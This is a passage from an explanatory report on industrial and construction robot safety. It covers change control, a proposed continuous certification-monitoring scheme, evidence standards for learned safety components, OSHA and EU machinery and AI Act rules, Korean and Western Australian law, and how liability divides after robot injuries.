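| Change | What may no longer hold | Who should approve | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gripper or heavier part | Stopping distance, contact force, clearance | Safety engineer, with the integrator's data | Stop at full speed and load; contact forces; reach towards the fence |
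| New safety setting | The limit itself and distances based on it | Authorised engineer and a second person | The changed function in every operating mode; new checksum |
| New software version | Paths, timing, behaviour after a fault | Safety engineer, with the supplier's list of changes | Stops, restarts and lost connections; trial runs with nobody inside |
| New map or route | Agreement between map and ground | Site supervisor who has inspected the route | Signs and barriers; a slow run; stops at each crossing |
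| New shelf, wall or machine | View, escape space, sensor coverage | Site supervisor and safety engineer | View from the reset button; a walk through the scanner fields; gaps where someone could be crushed |

If a heavier gripper makes the arm take longer to stop and the fence cannot move, the engineer can lower the arm's speed. She then has to enter the new limit in the safety controller and test it, because someone could later raise a speed that is set only in the program. An update to a learned controller needs more extensive trials than an update to a fixed program.

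For a map, the ground check has to come before the new route goes live, as the unmarked turning loop at Jimblebar showed.

Changes to a site's layout are the easiest to miss, because the people who make them may not know that they affect a robot. A warehouse team stacking pallets beside a robot cell would not think to ask a robot engineer first. Painted lines around the reset position and the scanner fields, with a phone number beside them, would help more than a form on the company's network. Replacing a broken part with an identical one can also change the boundary, because a new scanner of the same model may arrive with the manufacturer's default fields, which are the wrong shape for the site.

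After a change, the engineer should retest whatever depends on the altered part and record why the rest of the validation still holds. Requiring a full validation every time can lead crews to stop reporting changes. For example, they will soon stop reporting new gripper pads if each one requires a two-day validation instead of a half-hour stopping test.

Small changes also add up. Ten changes might each lengthen the stop by 0.01 seconds, which is too little to justify moving a gate. Together they add 0.1 seconds, enough time for a person to walk 16 cm. The engineer should therefore compare each result with the original acceptance test as well as the previous test.

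An urgent repair at night needs a procedure too, or people will improvise. The shift supervisor could allow the robot to run at reduced speed, with the gate locked and nobody inside, until an engineer reviews the change in the morning. If the new part fails its test, the crew can go back to the old one, provided they kept it and its settings.

### Can a machine be checked continuously?

Change control works only if someone notices the change. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) is a draft from the company Wybe Labs that extends the earlier ARC proposal. It proposes continuously measuring how far a machine has moved from the condition in which it passed certification. It defines that condition as a region of acceptable states, so the distance is zero anywhere inside the region and grows as the machine moves further outside it. A machine that exceeds the allowed margin loses some of its permissions.

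Companies track changes in the model, in the machine's abilities, in its performance at work and in its surroundings. Changes in the surroundings require a different response from the other changes. If a warehouse doubles the number of people in its aisles, the robot may still work just as it did when it was certified, but the certificate no longer describes the warehouse. Eide and Holt would then require a new certification or a revised operational design domain.

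One proposal for software that changes often is to approve a range of changes in advance, an idea borrowed from US regulation of medical devices. For example, a supplier could improve how a robot grips castings without a new approval if the arm's speed and reach stayed within agreed values. The same proposal would make permissions easier to lose than to gain. A confirmed bad result would automatically narrow what the machine may do, while a run of good results would only allow the operator to ask a person for more permissions.

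If the worst score ever recorded limited a robot for good, occasional sensor faults would gradually take away all its permissions. Eide and Holt therefore set a single bad score aside until a repeat or other evidence confirms it. Waiting is risky because a near miss may happen only once before the accident, so they make an exception for collisions, excessive force and a sudden exit from the permitted area, which trigger an immediate response. This exception covers the clearest cases but not a robot that passes 5 cm from someone's head without touching it.

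Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested the system on real or simulated machines, have no values for most of the thresholds, and have not worked out how to combine such different measurements into one distance. They also warn that the monitoring can fail, and that an attacker who falsifies its data could hide a fault or force a dangerous stop.

An operator can benefit from adopting only part of the scheme. Most robot controllers could log stopping times, gate openings, hours in bypass and the checksum of the safety settings. Operators could catch several of the problems described above by setting alerts for when a stop takes longer than 0.5 seconds or the gate opens six times as often as the integrator assumed. Each of these measurements has a known meaning and a known limit, which a single score for "distance from certification" does not yet have.

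### Learned components

ISO 13849-1 covers the development of safety software, but DGUV notes that its software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is meant to connect functional safety and AI, and it sorts uses of AI by how they can affect a safety function. The neural network that detects people in Huang and colleagues' system is part of the safety function, so it needs the strongest evidence. Their language model only helps during design, and engineers can check its output before the robot runs. A learned controller behind an independent safety layer is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. For example, if the controller drops more castings, people will open the gate more often.

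The report also sorts technologies by whether existing methods are good enough for them. Existing methods may be enough for a small model whose behaviour engineers can analyse completely. For a large network, engineers may have to assemble other evidence about its data, training and limits, and for some technologies nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough. This sorting helps engineers focus on the places where a wrong answer could hurt someone. But a technical report contains only guidance, so a supplier cannot prove conformity to it. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

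Testing alone is unlikely to provide the missing evidence. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, a company can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of level d, it needs three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take five years. If the supplier changes the model every month, hours logged on earlier versions are not direct evidence about the version in use.

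Suppliers can reply that simulation produces test hours much faster and that a conventional scanner can work alongside the model. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same person in one case in a million. But their mistakes may be related. If a tenth of the people the model misses are kneeling behind pallets, where the scanner cannot detect them either, the combined miss rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Simulation has a similar weakness, because it may contain only the people and pallets that its designers thought of.

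UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, requires a company to make a safety case. The company must address a long list of topics, including training data, maintenance and foreseeable misuse, get an independent assessment, and keep checking its claims against what happens in service. The standard prescribes no particular technology or minimum number of test miles. Critics can object that a company chooses its own argument and its own threshold for acceptable risk. Supporters answer that a fixed test would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to train for it, while a stated claim can be publicly shown to be false. That answer is convincing only if outsiders can read the claim and the incident data, which the standard does not guarantee.

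For machines that work near people today, the safety case is easiest to defend when the separate safety layer makes the final decision to stop, because a company can certify that layer's scanner, brakes and controller by established methods. This arrangement reduces productivity somewhat. Fixed limits also miss some hazards, such as the live cable, and for these there is no standard yet for collecting evidence about the model's judgement.

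## What does the law require, and who answers when a boundary fails?

In the United States, no federal workplace rule deals specifically with robots. Inspectors hold employers to general rules on lockout and guarding, and an injured worker who wants more than workers' compensation usually has to sue the robot's suppliers. The European Union regulates machines before they go on sale, and from January 2027 its rules will cover trained software that performs a safety function. South Korea and Western Australia put more of the responsibility on the people who run the company.

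### How OSHA applies general rules to robots

OSHA says it has no specific standards for the robotics industry. Its list of relevant rules and guidance includes the lockout and machine-guarding rules, but nothing on humanoids. OSHA also lists industry standards such as R15.06, but notes that they are not OSHA regulations.

The lockout rule covers servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start or stored energy could hurt someone. It covers normal production only if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard or put part of their body in the danger zone. Someone who opens the gate to free a jammed casting is therefore covered, even if the company calls the job production work. The rule exempts minor tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, if other measures protect the worker effectively. A company might claim this exemption for a jam that occurs every ten minutes, but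 it would struggle to show that a stop protects the worker effectively if a colleague outside the fence can reset it.

The word "unexpected" has also limited the rule. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for General Motors because its machines needed several steps to start and gave a warning first, so their start-up was not unexpected. OSHA proposed deleting the word in 2016 but dropped the proposal in 2019. A horn and a start-up delay may therefore help an employer in court even if they do little to protect a technician who is stuck behind a conveyor.

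The guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect people near a machine but mostly leaves the method open. Control Design, a trade magazine, calls it performance-based and says it needs a lot of interpretation. The guard must not depend on workers being skilled or attentive, so a painted line around a fast robot arm would not be enough. A federal appeals court has also read the rule narrowly. After a 12-pound workpiece flew out of a lathe and killed a worker at Loren Cook, a Missouri company, OSHA proposed penalties of $490,000. The court threw out the citation in 2015, holding that the rule covers hazards of routine operation, such as flying chips, and not the catastrophic ejection of a large object. The rule therefore might not cover a robot that throws a casting.

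When no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. Industry standards can help prove both. As early as 1987, OSHA told its staff they could use the R15.06 standard of the time.

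To cite an employer under a specific rule, OSHA must show that the rule applied, that the employer broke it and that workers were exposed to the hazard. If the employer contests the citation, OSHA must also prove that the employer knew of the violation or could have found out with reasonable care. The employer can argue in defence that a worker broke a company rule, but this works only if the company taught the rule, looked for violations and enforced it. A written ban on spare gate keys therefore does little to protect a company whose supervisors hand them out.

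A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract. OSHA says employers usually require compliance with R15.06 in the integrator's statement of work and check it during site acceptance. State-run safety programmes, such as Michigan's, must be at least as strict as OSHA's.

### How large are the penalties?

From January 2025, the maximum federal penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. A company pays only if an inspector finds the violation. In the invented example of the dusty sensor, a bypass saved 44 minutes a shift. If a stopped line costs $1,000 an hour, that is about $733 a shift, so the bypass saves more than the maximum serious penalty within 23 shifts and more than the maximum wilful penalty within 226.

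Penalties can be much larger when OSHA counts each violation separately. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama, entered a robotic station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and killed her. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.57 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies, mostly for wilful violations. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of wilfully breaking the lockout rule and causing her death. The court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution, and put it on probation for three years.

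The existing lockout rule covered that job. Ajin's case also shows how much the penalty depends on the employer's state of mind. For the same missing lock, an employer can face a five-figure penalty if OSHA calls the violation serious and a six-figure one if OSHA proves it was wilful.

### What changes on a building site

The lockout rule excludes construction work. The construction rules have a shorter section on electrical circuits. It requires workers to make de-energised equipment inoperative and tag it, but does not set out the full lockout programme that factories must have. Other construction rules require employers to inspect the site regularly, teach workers to recognise hazards and take unsafe machines out of use. During repairs to an earthmover, the crew must lower or block its bucket and stop the motor, unless the job requires the motor to run.

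The type of work decides which rules apply, so a large refit inside a factory may count as construction while an ordinary repair there does not. A contractor can avoid arguing over the difference by using personal locks on both kinds of job.

Some construction rules assume that a driver is present. An earthmover with an obstructed view to the rear may reverse only if it has an alarm or a worker signals that the way is clear. It is unclear how an inspector would judge the view from an excavator with an empty cab. Crane rules require employers to train workers about the swing of a crane's upper body and to mark the swing area with barriers, but these rules exclude excavators. If a driverless excavator's counterweight could crush someone against a wall, OSHA might have to rely on the general duty clause.

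Under OSHA's policy, several employers can be responsible for one hazard: the one that creates it, the one whose workers are exposed to it, the one responsible for correcting it and the one that controls the site. If a groundworks contractor runs a driverless excavator too close to a surveyor, OSHA could cite the contractor, the surveyor's employer and the general contractor. Each would have to show that it took reasonable steps within its own role.

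### The EU's new machinery rules

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It applies mainly to companies that make, import and sell machines, while employers' duties come from separate workplace laws. A manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the essential safety requirements and declare that the machine conforms.

**Protection against corruption.** Connecting a device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and record any interventions. Records of safety software uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years. An inspector could use them to find out whether someone changed a speed limit before an accident, which a checksum alone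 would not show.

**Autonomous mobile machinery.** A machine that drives itself must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or be able to detect nearby people and obstacles. Its remote supervisor, if it has one, may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. Under this rule, a supervisor could not restart a stuck excavator based only on a status message.

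The regulation uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" for systems whose behaviour develops through machine learning. A machine with such a system must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine's own learning nor its users may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. When learned software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data about them and keep it for a year.

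A manufacturer can assess many ordinary machines itself, but an outside body must assess a self-evolving component that performs a safety function. The law's wording leaves room for argument over whether this requirement covers a network that a company trains once and then freezes, since the network learned its behaviour from data but no longer evolves in service. A manufacturer that relies on such a network to detect people would be safer getting the outside assessment.

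A company that alters a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan the change and the change creates a new hazard or a higher risk that calls for significant new safeguards. The change can be physical or digital. Fitting an arm with a blade might qualify, and so might installing new software that lets the arm reach into a walkway.

### How the Omnibus changed the AI Act

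The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to many machines with learned safety functions, but a package of amendments called the Omnibus changed this in July 2026. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) moves machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements on training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

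| Date | What changes for machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements to apply |

The Omnibus also sets a date of 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, including some software that recruits workers or monitors their performance.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, says that manufacturers should in principle avoid two separate assessments of the same safety component, but that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text within two months, or four if they extend the period. A late objection could leave little time before the deadline.

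The AI requirements may take effect up to 18 months after the rest of the regulation, but the rules on self-evolving systems apply from January 2027. During the gap, a manufacturer can show conformity on AI matters by using standards the EU has recognised under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base risk assessments on current technical standards until recognised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For robots in general, Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 had an annex linking it to European law, while the 2025 edition is an international document without that automatic link. A manufacturer therefore needs to check whether the EU has recognised the new edition before relying on it as proof of conformity.

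The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for convenience, quality control or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A camera that rejects scratched castings would normally fall outside the definition, but it would be covered if it also signalled to the arm that a person had left the cell. The label "maintenance scheduling" should not determine whether the agent that slowed the paint-shop fan is a safety component.

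### Korea and Western Australia

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022, the people who run a company face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) if their failure to set up and maintain a safety system causes a worker's death. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The law also covers contractors' workers at places the company controls. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a one-year prison sentence for the head of Hankuk Steel after a steel plate killed a contractor's worker.

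After a death like the one at Ottogi SF, prosecutors could therefore look beyond the colleague's mistake and ask whether management had provided locks, checked that workers used them and kept untrained people out. Severe punishment may make directors pay attention, but it may also lead companies to produce documents that protect directors rather than workers.

Western Australia's work health and safety law, which has covered mines since March 2022, requires a business to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. Designers, manufacturers and suppliers have their own duties, and company officers must take active steps to ensure the business complies. Mine operators must also run a safety management system and plan for major hazards. The maximum penalty for industrial manslaughter is 20 years in prison for an individual.

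Whether a safeguard is "reasonably practicable" depends on the risk and the available remedies, so an operator cannot simply declare it too difficult. The Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales, which has a similar law, rejected collision avoidance on this ground but installed it soon after the collision. An inspector would have good reason to question the earlier judgement, though the later installation does not prove it was unlawful.

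### Why injured workers sue the supplier

Under US workers' compensation, an injured employee receives medical care and part of their lost wages without having to prove fault, but usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. Workers' compensation does not pay for pain and suffering. A badly injured worker who wants full damages therefore looks for another company to sue, such as the robot's manufacturer, the integrator or a contractor.

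Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and the robot manufacturer FANUC for $51 million (Rohrlich, 2025, *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million after assembly-line robot knocks him unconscious*). According to Manufacturing Dive, he was helping a Tesla engineer take apart a FANUC robot in Fremont, California, on 22 July 2023. The complaint says the engineer was trying to remove a motor at the robot's base when the arm released with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes), throwing Hinterdobler to the floor and knocking him unconscious. He claims about $1 million in medical costs so far.

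The suit began in a California state court in July 2025 and moved to federal court that September. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that workers' compensation is the plaintiff's only remedy. The press has not reported a ruling on that request, and no court has decided who was at fault.

If the complaint is accurate, switching off the robot would not have made the repair safe. In many industrial robots, the joint motor also contains the brake, so removing the motor can free an arm that a spring or weight is pushing. The lockout rule requires workers to release or restrain stored energy before they start work. The claims against Tesla may not survive, but if they do, the question would be whether Tesla provided a safe procedure. The claims against FANUC would depend on whether the design or the warnings were inadequate for a foreseeable repair.

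Hinterdobler says Tesla later introduced new rigging and safety procedures for this robot. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using such improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Hinterdobler could still use them for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by Tesla that a safer procedure had been impossible.

Exceptions to the employer's protection vary by state. In Michigan, a worker or their family must generally show that the employer intended the injury, or knew that one was certain to happen and wilfully disregarded it, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. This standard makes the alleged bypass key especially important in the suit over Ronald Adams's death at Dundee, and makes the judge's refusal to dismiss the case significant.

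### How the blame and the bill divide

A robot manufacturer is usually responsible for defects in the arm, its design and its warnings. An integrator is responsible for the finished cell, including the fence and the stopping distances. US courts often protect the manufacturer of a component that is not itself defective from claims about a dangerous finished product, unless the manufacturer took a substantial part in integrating it. This rule helps a company that sold only the arm if the integrator then put the gate too close to it. It would help FANUC less, because Hinterdobler's claim concerns the arm itself.

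A contractor is responsible for its own work, such as a repair that leaves an interlock disconnected. The operator is responsible for maintenance, training and later changes to the site. But it may owe its own injured workers only workers' compensation benefits, so it can pay the least even when it is most to blame.

Suppose a jury values an injury at $4 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the employer, 30% to the integrator and 10% to the robot manufacturer. In a state where each supplier pays only its own share, the two suppliers pay $1.6 million, and the worker may never recover most of the rest. Where suppliers are liable for the whole sum, they may have to pay $4 million between them, although the employer was mostly at fault. Many states combine these rules. The compensation insurer can often claim back some of its payments from the worker's award.

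Suppliers try to shift the cost by contract, though a contract does not itself prevent accidents. Litton could not recover from Ford what it paid for Robert Williams's death without an express agreement that Ford would reimburse it. An integrator should therefore get written promises from the operator on training, locks and later changes, and a written agreement on who pays if the operator breaks them.

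A new EU product liability directive will make claims against suppliers easier. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control. These rules are important for learned controllers because an injured worker has no practical way to find out why a model produced one movement rather than another.

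### Should there be rules written for robots?

Supporters of robot-specific rules can argue that a general duty gives a small company too little detail. A rule could forbid restarting a cell until someone has checked every corner, or require a driverless excavator to stop within a tested distance. Companies would know their obligations before an accident, and inspectors would not have to prove each time that the industry recognised the hazard. Industry standards provide such detail, but companies have to buy them, and in the US they are not binding unless a law or contract adopts them.

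Opponents reply that detailed rules go out of date. Between 1981 and 2010, OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety rule, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Since 1988, OSHA's rule for mechanical power presses has allowed a light curtain to start the press, but only with outside validation. No organisation offered that validation, so US factories did not use the method. Guidance can change faster. OSHA, NIOSH and the robot industry's trade association began working together in 2017, and NIOSH's *OSHA alliance provides important workplace safety updates for technical guide assessing robot* (2022) announced the new chapter for inspectors less than five years later. General duties also suit how engineers work, since Robotics 24/7's *OSHA and Robotics* describes a risk assessment as the first step in designing any robot.

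Korea and Japan have robot-specific rules. Korea requires a fence at least 1.8 metres high where a robot could injure someone, and workers must stop the robot and lock or tag its start switch during repairs. Japan also requires fencing for most industrial robots. Both countries later had to accommodate robots that can safely work near people. The rules still give inspectors something definite to check. At Ottogi SF, the ministry could look for a missing lock or tag without first deciding whether the danger was widely known.

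For fenced robots in US factories, better enforcement of the lockout rule would probably save more lives than a new rule, since the lockout rule already covers most of the repairs in which people die. The case for specific rules is stronger on construction sites, where the lockout rule does not apply and some older rules were written for machines with drivers. A short rule could require a tested function that stops the machine when someone is within its reach, a lock that prevents remote restarts, and reports of near misses. It could leave the choice of sensor to the manufacturer, so better technology would not make the rule obsolete.
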